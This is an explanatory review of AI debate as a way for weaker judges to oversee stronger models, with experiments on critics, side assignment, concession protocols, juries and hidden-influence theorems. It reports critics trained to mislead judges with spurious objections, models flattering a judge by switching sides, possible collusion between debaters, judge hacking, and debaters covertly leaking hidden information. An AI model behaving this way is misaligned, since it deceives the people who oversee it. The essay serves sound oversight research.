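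Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic with access to the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. The limiting factor here seems to have been the judge, rather than weak debaters as in the hidden-text experiments.

It is less clear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic made them more convincing and less accurate, and adding a critic reversed this. But selecting the strongest critiques gave no measurable improvement over using ordinary ones. The main experiments covered only 28 problems, so they could have missed a small benefit.

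In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that was not trained alongside the proposer worked no better than having no critic. This may depend on how heavily the proposer's answers are optimized against the critic. Picking the best of ten or twenty solutions gives few chances for an error the fixed critic misses to get through, whereas long training gives thousands. Until someone compares the two methods on the same problems, it is safer to train the critic too.

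Training can still work when the critic misleads the judge. Kenton and colleagues describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), on easier problems, in which the proposer's accuracy rose even as the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. This can happen because the proposer learns from differences in reward. In a hypothetical case where a badly misled judge accepts 30 percent of correct solutions and 10 percent of incorrect ones, the proposer still earns more reward by being right.

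In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a dishonest critic for this reason. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt, and they plan to keep only the proposer's first answer after training. They still worry about the critic's capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws, because limits on such tactics could also block a valid objection. They add that even in theory debate works only if both models try to win, since already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge.

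A critic that bluffs is a more direct problem for someone who reads the debate to decide for themselves than for a developer who keeps only the first answer. A protocol that trains good proposers may still produce debates that nobody should rely on.

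## Whether to assign the sides or let the debaters choose

The debates in the previous section had different rules for deciding what each model argues. Khan and colleagues assigned the sides at random, so one copy of the model always defended a wrong answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic could agree with the proposer, so neither model had to defend a falsehood, but some debates contained no disagreement. The rule affects what the judge hears and, if a developer trains the models on the verdicts, what the models learn.

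### What the judge gains from assigned sides

Two copies of the same model usually give the same answer. Suppose the model is wrong on 16 percent of questions. If both copies can choose their side, the judge may hear two speeches for the wrong answer on those questions and none for the right one. Assigning the sides guarantees that the judge hears a case for each answer, though both answers could be wrong. Experimenters make sure that one is right, but someone who uses debate on an open question first has to get the right answer into the two options.

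Random assignment also stops the judge from treating the side a model argues as evidence. If a model picks its own side and is right 84 percent of the time, a judge can be right just as often by always siding with it and ignoring the arguments. That is a sensible shortcut as long as the model is honest, but a dishonest model could build up a good record and then exploit it. If a coin toss decides which answer the model defends, the judge learns nothing from its record and has to rely on the arguments.

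Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that even a possibly scheming model can choose its own answer, as long as developers train it to produce the most convincing answers and justifications it can. This would work if the truth were usually the easiest answer to defend, since a model trained only to convince would then choose it. When a false answer is easier to defend, the same training would lead the model to choose that answer, and in a consultancy nobody would argue against it.

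### What assignment asks of the models

With assigned sides, half of all speeches defend a wrong answer, often one the model would have rejected. Developers train most models to be honest, so a model assigned the wrong answer may argue badly or refuse. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 report by David Rein that models trained on human feedback often refuse to argue for incorrect positions. Refusals make debate look better than it is, because the judge reaches the right answer without having to see through a lie.

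If developers train debaters on the verdicts, they face the opposite problem. Suppose the judge is right in 75 percent of debates. In the other 25 percent, the copy defending the wrong answer wins, and training reinforces whatever it did to win. This teaches the model to make falsehoods convincing, which it might also do outside debates. The same training also teaches the model to expose falsehoods, and the copy defending the right answer wins three times as often. Judges may therefore still benefit overall, depending on which skill improves faster.

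### A comparison from 2024

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared assigned sides, chosen sides and a direct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, judged. The study used 128 questions from each of nine collections. In three, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. In five others, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, nobody had extra information. The last used images that everyone could see.

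With assigned sides, debate beat consultancy on every type of question. The comparison with judges answering alone, shown in the table, was less favourable to debate.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The two middle rows are the fairest test. Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had little to learn from debaters that were copies of itself when nothing was hidden from it. Debate made no clear difference on the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge. Judges did better when they could read the hidden article than after any debate.

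For the chosen-side comparison, Kenton and colleagues asked the arguing model directly for its answer. It was right on 88 percent of the questions with an article, 84 percent of those with nothing hidden and 71 percent of those with images. When the model defended its own answer without an opponent, judges believed it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. When a second copy defended the other answer, judges rejected far more of the model's wrong answers, but also more of its right ones.

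Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. Suppose, with invented rates, that when the model argues alone, a judge accepts 90 percent of its right choices and 90 percent of its wrong ones. With an opponent, the judge accepts 80 percent of the right choices and 50 percent of the wrong ones.

| Model's choice is right | Judge's accuracy, model alone | Judge's accuracy, with an opponent | Wrong choices caught, model alone | Wrong choices caught, with an opponent |
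|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% of the time | 77% | 75% | 10% | 50% |
| 71% of the time | 67% | 71% | 10% | 50% |

At these rates, the opponent improves accuracy only if the model is right less than 80 percent of the time. A judge who accepted every choice would be right 84 and 71 percent of the time, at least about as often as under either arrangement, but would catch no mistakes. That may be fine for someone who just wants an answer from a reliable model, but it is useless to a developer who trains the model on the verdicts, since the model would earn the same reward for wrong answers as for right ones.

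The real results were broadly similar. When the article was hidden from the judges, they were more accurate if the model argued unopposed for the answer it chose than if it had an opponent. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well either way, and weaker judges did worse when the model had an opponent.

However, for this comparison the researchers reused the debates with assigned sides and marked whichever copy was defending the model's own answer. The results therefore show how judges treat a model's own answer with and without an opponent, but not whether a model argues differently when told it can choose its side.

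In this comparison, judges found it harder to reject a wrong answer that the consultant model had chosen than one it had been told to defend. Kenton and colleagues suggest that models mostly choose wrong answers on hard questions, whereas random assignment also produces wrong answers to easy questions, where judges can easily spot them. An experimenter who tests only randomly assigned answers may therefore overestimate how many of a model's real mistakes a judge would catch.

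The study is also relevant to whether training would improve honest arguments faster than dishonest ones. Every debater won more often when it defended the correct answer. Khan and colleagues found that this advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive, but Kenton and colleagues found no clear increase when nothing was hidden from the judge. In both studies, honesty training may also have made the debaters worse at arguing for wrong answers.

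The researchers read 24 debates, drawn from two collections, that the strongest judge had decided wrongly. They blamed weak arguments by the honest debater in only three. In 14, the judge reasoned badly or paid too little attention, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw. In six more, the question was ambiguous, and the other debater won by reading it in a way that suited its answer.

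### Whether models argue better for what they believe

A model that mistakenly believes a wrong answer isn't lying when it defends that answer, and may argue as well as an honest model defending the truth. Most debate experiments still treat defending a wrong answer as lying. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured models' beliefs before they debated.

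The researchers put 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion to four models: o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one dilemma, a scientist must decide whether to keep working on an invention after realising that the military will probably use it for mass destruction. Each model answered every question five times and then answered reworded versions. The researchers kept the 145 questions on which all four models gave consistent answers, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs.

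The researchers then told a model about a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief, and asked which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, but rarely switched when they were given no description of the judge. Letting models choose can therefore produce flattery instead of honest disagreement, and if the judge is mistaken, the model may reinforce the mistake.

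In the debates, each model argued both sides of every question. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to stay objective. All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. In another of the dilemmas, a judge is offered a bribe to free a guilty defendant. Presumably every model opposes taking the bribe, including the one that judged the debate, so the side against it would win whether or not its advocate was sincere. Across repeated debates on the same question, the judging model picked the same side about 85 percent of the time, whoever was arguing, and Carro and colleagues accept that its own beliefs probably played a substantial part. A better test would use questions on which the debating models disagree,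 so that each side sometimes has a sincere advocate and sometimes an insincere one.

The researchers also had GPT-5 compare single arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief. GPT-5 rated the insincere arguments as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Yet the insincere side lost more debates, as one would expect if the judge already leaned towards the side the debater believed. A developer who selects arguments for apparent quality might therefore favour insincere ones.

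Carro and colleagues suggest a different explanation, based on research on human liars. Lying takes mental effort, and liars often tell longer, more elaborate stories, which may seem higher quality. They doubt this applies to language models, with good reason, because a model does about the same amount of computation for each word whichever side it defends.

### How far the human evidence on sincerity carries over

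Research on people seems to favour letting debaters choose their sides, since participants in Charlan Nemeth's research responded better to a sincere dissenter than to a devil's advocate with the same script.

But Nemeth's participants faced a single role-player whom they could dismiss while keeping their own view. In an AI debate with assigned sides, both speakers are playing a role, so a judge who discounts role-players has to discount both equally and still choose between them. Nemeth also measured the thoughts and solutions people produced, while a debate judge only has to pick the right answer.

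A colleague who sincerely disagrees may have read a different report or have more experience of similar cases. Two copies of one model have the same training, so agreement between them is little more evidence than one copy's answer. If they disagree, it may only mean that the model has low confidence in either answer. Two models from different developers are more like two colleagues, although much of their training text is the same.

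It is also hard to tell whether a model is sincere. Carro and colleagues checked whether a model's answers were consistent, which they admit is a fairly weak measure of sincerity. A model that had learned to hide its real assessment could give the same false answer every time.

People tend to come to believe the side they are assigned to defend. This is less of a problem with models, because a model's parameters do not change while it debates. The organiser can delete the conversation and put the next question to a fresh copy. The effect can last only if a developer trains the model on its debates.

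### Letting a model concede

In a debate with fixed sides, a model must keep arguing for its side even if it finds that side is wrong. Jiang and colleagues tested a cooperative alternative called disagreement resolution. Two models begin with different answers. In each round, each model identifies the point their disagreement depends on, gives its confidence, and then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds. A weaker model then reads the discussion and decides.

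The researchers used two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, on three sets of very hard multiple-choice questions. They kept the 620 cases in which the two models disagreed and exactly one of them was right. The table shows the average accuracy of the verdicts.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
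| Each model argues separately, without replying | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always following the stronger model of the pair | 64.6% |

The gain of 13 points over debate is large, and it held up in 11 of 12 comparisons when the researchers balanced the cases so that each model was right about half the time. But the experiment tests a rule against changing answers. It does not compare assigned with chosen sides, because the models in the debates were defending their own original answers.

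The last row of the table shows that someone who knew which model was stronger could have done slightly better than both methods by ignoring the discussion and relying on that model alone. On average, disagreement resolution beat the stronger model in the pairing of GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, but not in the other pairing.

A formula from the paper shows where the gains and losses come from. Accuracy is roughly *T* + *qD*, where *T* is the share of cases in which both models end up right, *D* is the share in which they still disagree, and *q* is how often the judge picks the right side of a disagreement. Cases in which both end up wrong add nothing, because the judge almost always accepts an answer that both models support (GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of 607 in the experiment). The full formula allows for the rare exceptions.

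Suppose the judge is right in 55 percent of disagreements. The table works out two invented cases.

| Both models right | Both models wrong | Still disagree | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 25% | 30% | 45 + 0.55 × 30 = 61.5% |
| 25% | 45% | 30% | 25 + 0.55 × 30 = 41.5% |

The models agree equally often in both rows, so a judge who sees only the agreement cannot tell which row applies. Suppose the judge would have been right on 55 percent of all questions if the models had kept to their sides. Conceding then raises accuracy by 6.5 points in the first row and lowers it by 13.5 in the second. Letting models concede helps if their agreements are right more often than the judge would have been on the same questions. In the first row 64 percent of the agreements are right, compared with 36 percent in the second.

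The rule also explains why a more accurate judge gains less. If the judge is right in 70 percent of disagreements, conceding in the first row gives 66 percent accuracy, while fixed sides give 70 percent. Jiang and colleagues found this pattern when they varied the judge for GPT-4o and Claude. The weakest judges did about 6 points better with disagreement resolution, and stronger ones did about 3 or 4 points better with debate.

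The drawback of letting debaters agree is that they can agree on a wrong answer. The models in the experiment ended up agreeing in about 98 percent of cases, so most of the wrong verdicts must have come from cases where one model had persuaded the other to give up the right answer. GPT-4o was especially easy to sway. It switched answers in 86 percent of its moves, and about two in five of those switches were away from the right answer.

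On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three sets, judges were right about 57 percent of the time when GPT-4o and Claude argued separately. The same judges were right only about 38 percent of the time after the two models had discussed their answers, because the discussion had removed useful disagreement.

The method also relies on honest participants. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably. They say that a fundamentally dishonest model would be a similar problem for debate, but that seems too generous to their method. In a debate, an honest model keeps objecting whatever the dishonest one says. If the honest model is allowed to concede, the dishonest one can win by persuading it, and the judge then sees no objection.

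Using two copies of one model would make it more likely that both debaters start out wrong. If two models are each wrong on 20 percent of questions, both start out wrong on 4 percent when their errors are independent, but on 20 percent when they are copies that make the same mistakes. The experiment did not test this case, because one of the models was always right at the start.

A designer could combine the two approaches by letting the models try to agree and then assigning a fresh copy to argue against whatever answer they agree on. Like a devil's advocate in a unanimous group, the copy would make the case for the rejected answer, but it would also raise some false alarms.

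### Assigning jobs instead of answers

Developers can also assign each model a role without assigning an answer. One model chooses an answer, and another checks it and is free to agree. Elasky and colleagues found that such a critic helped in three programming and puzzle pairings. In those pairings, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions than under consultancy and rejected right ones about as often, apparently because the critic had no need to invent objections.

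Training can take away the freedom to choose a side. In the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a critic received no reward for confirming a correct solution and winning all eight votes, but received 0.25 for a false objection that won two of the eight. The critic had no assigned answer, but the reward effectively assigned it a side by favoring objections, which would explain why it stopped agreeing.

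A developer could instead reward the critic whenever the judge's verdict matches the critic's opinion, even when the critic agrees with the proposer. But then both models would be rewarded if the critic approved everything and the judge agreed, which brings back the problem of shared error.

Theorists have designed roles for debaters that avoid some of these difficulties. They start from the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many smaller claims so that the opponent knows something is wrong but can't tell which piece. In earlier protocols, the honest debater then loses because it has to point to the flaw.

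Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. The prover makes a claim and splits it into smaller ones. The estimator only has to estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true, and the prover then disputes one of those estimates. An estimator that can't locate the flaw in an argument can still lower its estimates a little for all the smaller claims.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, propose a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. They call the two models Alice and Bob:

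1. Alice answers the question, splits it into smaller claims and says which of them are true. A rule agreed beforehand, such as a majority vote, must lead from those claims to her answer.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive her answer is to errors in the smaller claims. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one of the claims at random, using odds that he works out from the same calculation, and Alice splits that claim in the same way.
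4. After a fixed number of splits, a human judge checks the one claim that is left. Alice wins if the judge agrees with what she said about it.

For example, suppose Alice says that most of the 99 papers on a subject, 66 of them, support some assumption. If fewer than half actually do, she must have misreported at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has about a one in four chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single misreported paper could change the result, and a random check would find it just 2 percent of the time. Bob can then show that her answer is too fragile, and she loses without anyone reading a paper.

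With three rounds of splitting and a one in four chance of success in each, a single run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer. Repeating the process 191 times raises that chance to at least 95 percent. The judge would then check 191 small claims, while the complete argument could contain 99 × 99 × 99, or nearly a million.

Neither model has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. Alice picks her own answer, and Bob only has to understand how the smaller claims support the conclusion. He doesn't need an opinion about the answer or the claims, so his sincerity hardly matters. He also can't invent an objection, because he either proves that the argument is fragile or draws a claim at random.

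Li and colleagues prove that if Alice's answer is right, and she can split it into robust claims and judge each one correctly, she wins whatever Bob does. If her answer is wrong, Bob has at least the calculated chance of catching her in each run, whatever she does. These results hold for every individual question, while the earlier prover-estimator guarantee is weaker and holds only on average over many questions. The estimator's best strategy can also depend in complicated ways on what the prover does. Training should be easier when each model has one best strategy regardless of its opponent.

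The guarantees require arguments that can survive a few errors, such as those that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, like the clues about Abbottabad. A 99-step proof that fails if any step is wrong does not qualify, because Bob would have only about a 1 percent chance of drawing a single bad step. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such arguments if it uses human judgment only for verdicts on particular claims.

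The theory also treats the human judge's answer to each small claim as correct by definition, but real judges make mistakes. If the judge is wrong about 1 percent of the small claims, an honest Alice will lose at least one of 191 runs about 85 percent of the time. The organiser could tolerate a few losses, but an honest Alice would lose about 2 runs on average and a dishonest one as few as 5. Telling them apart reliably would take many more runs.

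A team could use the main idea without the full protocol by asking a model to list the claims that support its answer and estimate how many could be false without changing the conclusion. If the number is zero, the team should check every claim or ask for an argument that would hold even if some claims were false. Otherwise, it can check a random sample of the claims, which the model cannot predict and no debater chooses.

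## Choosing the judge and combining several verdicts

Two judges can read the same debate and reach different verdicts. Their verdicts depend partly on what they already believe, how sure they are of it, how much of the argument they can check, and whether they gain from one of the answers.

A judge's prior belief can affect the verdict even if the judge weighs arguments perfectly. Suppose a debate triples the odds a judge gives to the true answer. A judge who starts at 50 percent ends at 75 percent and gives the right verdict. One who starts at 20 percent moves almost as far, to 43 percent, but still gives the wrong verdict.

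A judge needs to know the subject to test an objection rather than take it on trust. Whether or not judges know the subject, a stake in the result can distort their verdict, and in 1976 neither the advisory board nor the head of the CIA was neutral. An organiser can, however, give judges a useful stake in being accurate by scoring them on the probability they put on the correct answer, as the 2023 experiment with university debaters did.

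### People who start with opposite beliefs

Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people and picked 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to act as judges. The judges assessed specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued over three rounds, and the judges could question it. The table shows how often the judges were right.

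| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |

A person's general outlook was a poor guide to their accuracy on these claims, since mainstream judges and sceptics began almost equally accurate. Debate then improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The paper's abstract presents a much larger benefit for mainstream judges (15 points against 5), but those figures are the gaps between debate and consultancy, and they differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. When a consultant argued against a correct answer, mainstream judges kept that answer 39 percent of the time and sceptics 61 percent. Perhaps sceptics are more used to distrusting a confident adviser, but the study is too small to rule out chance.

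Carro and colleagues (2026) recorded people's answers before and after argument, on subjects chosen because most people have only weak opinions about them. They wrote ten specific questions about each of ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Participants first said whether they thought the development existed, then chose between two statements about it. For example, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it funded research into them and gave up. Someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the second, which is false.

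Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued assigned sides for three rounds, using at most 100 words per turn. The researchers kept 507 of roughly 690 recruits, though the detailed results add up to 493.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, and consultancy did not raise it. People who began with the wrong general belief improved most, from 20 to 44 percent, but were still wrong more than half the time. Those who began with the right belief improved from 62 to 70 percent. The overall gain from debate was statistically significant after the Holm correction, which demands stronger evidence when a study makes many comparisons, but the separate gains of the two belief groups were not. Chance could also explain the difference between the final scores after debate and consultancy, given groups of 92 and 80 people.

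Two further experiments give a better estimate of the gain because their participants also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. The table below converts the published percentages into numbers of people.

| What followed the debate | People | Right before | Corrected | Misled | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92 | 38 | 19 | 4 | 53 |
| Discussion with other people | 127 | 66 | 21 | 7 | 80 |
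| Discussion with two AI models | 105 | 53 | 18 | 14 | 57 |
| Total | 324 | 157 | 58 | 25 | 190 |

Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48 to 59 percent. The gain of 10 points is still worthwhile, but it is well below the headline gain of 16 points, which comes from the most favourable of the three groups. Debate corrected 35 percent of the wrong answers and overturned 16 percent of the right ones. At those rates, it would lower the accuracy of any judge who is already right more than about 69 percent of the time.

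Confidence after the debate was a moderately good guide to accuracy. In the pool that Carro and colleagues analysed, 61 percent of all verdicts were right, compared with 74 percent of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75 percent, and 28 percent of the verdicts met it. People who had been less sure beforehand gained about 4 points more from the debate, but this difference could be due to chance.

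Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same development. They were right 51 percent of the time on the first question before the debate and 58 percent of the time on the second question after it. The researchers saw this as a sign that the benefit transfers. It may, but 58 percent was not reliably better than guessing, and the second question may have been easier.

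### Models as judges

A developer who trains a model through debate needs many thousands of verdicts, and each session in the COVID-19 study took a person about 11 minutes, so models will have to give most verdicts. Carro and colleagues had eight models judge the same debates.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
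| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 59% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were clearly more than chance. The larger models already answered most questions correctly, so they had little room to improve. But GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were about equally accurate without debate, and debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate and Claude less. It corrected 13 of GPT-5.2's 30 wrong answers and overturned 2 of its 168 right ones. For Claude, it corrected 5 of 28 and overturned 17 of 162. Unaided accuracy is therefore not enough to choose a judge by.

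The small models were very sensitive to the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83 percent of the time when the case for the true answer came first and 42 percent when it came second. Gemma's figures were 68 and 27 percent. The researchers scored the two orders separately, so averaging each judge's probabilities from the two orders before reaching a verdict might have prevented some of the decline.

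To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed models to hold a right or wrong general belief. With a wrong belief, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13 to 8 percent after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4 to 20 percent. But the researchers told the judge both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the reasons were strong enough. A model that keeps a false answer may just be following the first instruction, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would treat its own mistakes.

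Rahman and colleagues tried something similar by giving GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their participants. With these personas, GPT-4o was right 78.5 percent of the time after debate, compared with 70 percent for both the participants and GPT-4o without a persona. But the personas didn't make it a better substitute for human judges, since its verdicts matched those of the people it was imitating only 66 percent of the time, slightly less often than they did without a persona.

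More argument can partly make up for a weaker judge. In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, letting the proposer reply made the model trained under a weakened judge nearly as accurate as the one trained under the normal judge without a reply. The weakened judge was still worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and it deteriorated during training at about the same rate.

### What a vote adds

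Organisers can also use several judges. Jury theorems relate the quality of a group's decisions to its size, given certain assumptions about its members, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the first one in 1785, for a group voting on a question with two possible answers.

If three judges are independent and each is right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The table also gives figures for nine judges.

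| Judges | One | Three | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each right 60% of the time, independent | 60% | 65% | 73% |
| Each right 45% of the time, independent | 45% | 43% | 38% |
| Each right 60% of the time, always making the same errors | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Voting magnifies whatever tendency the judges already have. It helps when they are usually right and make different mistakes. Averaging improved the intelligence analysts' probabilities for the same reason.

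Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three after the experiment. The members of each group had read the same debate but never met. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. They then weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, so that one judge at 90 could outvote two at 40 and 45. With weighting, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the best result in the study. Both gains remained statistically significant after the Holm correction.

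Most of that rise came from the debate rather than the vote. Individual group members became about 13 points more accurate. If independent judges improve from 47 to 60 percent, a majority of three improves from 46 to 65 percent, matching the observed gain of 19 points. It is fairer to compare the panels with single judges after the debate, who were right about 59 percent of the time. By that comparison, a panel of three added perhaps 4 to 6 points for three times the work. Weighting by confidence changed the result in only two more groups out of 72, too few to show that it helps.

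Independent verdicts are harder to get from models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges labelled 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A panel of *k* judges with an average correlation of *r* is equivalent to about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes, or 2.2 in this case. Adding more similar judges would never raise that number above 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

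Asking the same model several times has the same limitation. It averages out random variation between attempts, but it doesn't help when an argument fools the model nearly every time.

### Letting the judges confer

Discussion could in principle do better than a vote, because one judge may have noticed a flaw that the others missed. Carro and colleagues put 127 people who had read a debate into chat rooms, with two to four judges and a neutral coordinator in each. After 3 to 10 minutes of discussion, accuracy went from 63 to 62 percent, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who conferred with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54 to 57 percent, which could be chance, and confidence also rose. Unlike the groups in the hidden-information experiments, these judges had all read the same text, so they had few new facts to share.

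A majority can lead a correct judge to change its answer. Researchers built panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed a narrow majority to hold either the right or the wrong general belief. In panels of three, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rate was 54 percent for the minority and 5 percent for the majority.

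Minority judges with the right general belief gave up a correct answer in 26 percent of cases, while those with the wrong belief gave up an incorrect one in 18 percent. The judges who were right switched more often even though they had reported more confidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive in such panels, which would count against the premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Their data give strong evidence of pressure to conform, but the difference between 26 and 18 percent was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

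Requiring consensus lowered the panels' accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. But 4 percent of panels failed to agree, and the researchers counted these as wrong, which may explain much of the drop.

Mixed panels did better. With seven judges drawn from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent, and minority judges now gave up wrong answers more often than right ones (28 versus 11 percent). The judges also had different demographic personas, so it's unclear whether the models or the personas made the difference. The researchers also didn't test a simple vote in mixed panels, which might have done as well with less computation.

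For now, an organiser should collect each judge's verdict privately and count the verdicts. If the judges then confer, the organiser should keep the original count, because discussion may produce agreement and confidence without new evidence.

### Juries as protection against a debater that exploits the judge

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgment, limited attention and limited expertise among the bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. A debater trained to win has a reason to find and exploit these weaknesses, a practice researchers call judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue on theoretical grounds in another 2026 paper that diverse juries may reduce the danger.

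Jury theorems are less reassuring here than average accuracy suggests, because a majority vote increases errors on questions that most judges get wrong. Suppose judges are right 75 percent of the time on 70 ordinary questions, but only 25 percent of the time on 30 questions that touch a common misconception. Their overall accuracy is 60 percent, and a jury of three raises it to about 64. However, accuracy rises from 75 to 84 percent on the ordinary questions and falls from 25 to 16 percent on the others. A debater that learns to steer every argument towards the misconception will therefore be more likely to mislead the jury than a single judge.

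A jury protects against this only if its members have different weaknesses. If one judge is too impressed by equations, another by official sources and a third by a confident tone, a debater who fools only one of them loses the vote two to one. A capable debater might still fit all three tricks into one speech. Short word limits would make this harder. So would drawing each jury at random from a large and varied pool, because the debater would then need an argument that works on most of the pool.

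Panels of identical models lack such variety. When two of the three judges held the wrong general belief, the majority was right 12 percent of the time both before and after the debate. Adding judges didn't help much, since panels of seven with a wrong majority reached only 21 percent. These experiments don't test the proposal directly. The researchers did not train the debaters to exploit anyone, and they accept that their results describe average debates rather than the worst that a debater could do.

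Another approach is to accept that the judge will make some systematic errors and look for arguments that don't depend on them. The Alignment Forum post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that a judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, tries to establish a claim, and her opponent, Bob, may tamper with some of the judge's answers. If Alice still wins, her argument does not rest on a few answers that might be mistaken. This would protect against shared errors, which a jury cannot outvote, provided that the share of errors is small. A debater that can mislead the judge on most of the questions it raises would break that assumption.

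### Influence beyond the verdict

A judge who reaches the right verdict may still come away with a false or one-sided impression of something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who wants readers to blame poor maintenance can prove that the bridge is unsafe using only true statements, all chosen because they point to neglect.

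The opponent has little reason to correct this impression. It has to argue that the bridge is safe, so mentioning a design flaw that might clear the maintenance crew would damage its case. Debate gives each side an incentive to expose errors that affect the verdict, but not to supply missing context on other matters.

Holland and colleagues study the problem mathematically in a debate about a long computation. At each step, one debater reports the probability of the next result, and a cross-examiner can challenge the report. The debater secretly shifts every report slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact unrelated to the verdict. If each shift is smaller than 1/(16*d*), where *d* grows with the computation's sensitivity to errors, the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. But the transcript still reveals information about the hidden fact, and the amount grows in proportion to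 the number of steps and the square of the shift.

This leak is very slow. In their protocol *d* is at least 150, so the largest safe shift is 1/2,400, and revealing one yes-or-no fact would take roughly a million steps. A debate of three short speeches could not carry such a signal. The bridge example is the more practical worry because a few well-chosen facts are enough, but the theorem doesn't measure how strongly such a selection would influence a reader.

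As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the cross-examiner challenge a constant lean across many reports. Random errors largely cancel out over a window of *W* steps but a constant lean does not, so the check can detect a lean as small as about 1/(*d*√*W*). The window must cover more than 256 steps to catch leans too small to affect the debater's chance of winning. With the check in place, an honest debater with a correct claim still wins at least 60 percent of the time, while a debater with a detectable lean wins less than 1 percent of the time. However, the check gives the judge more to verify, and it would not help with the bridge, where each individual report is accurate.

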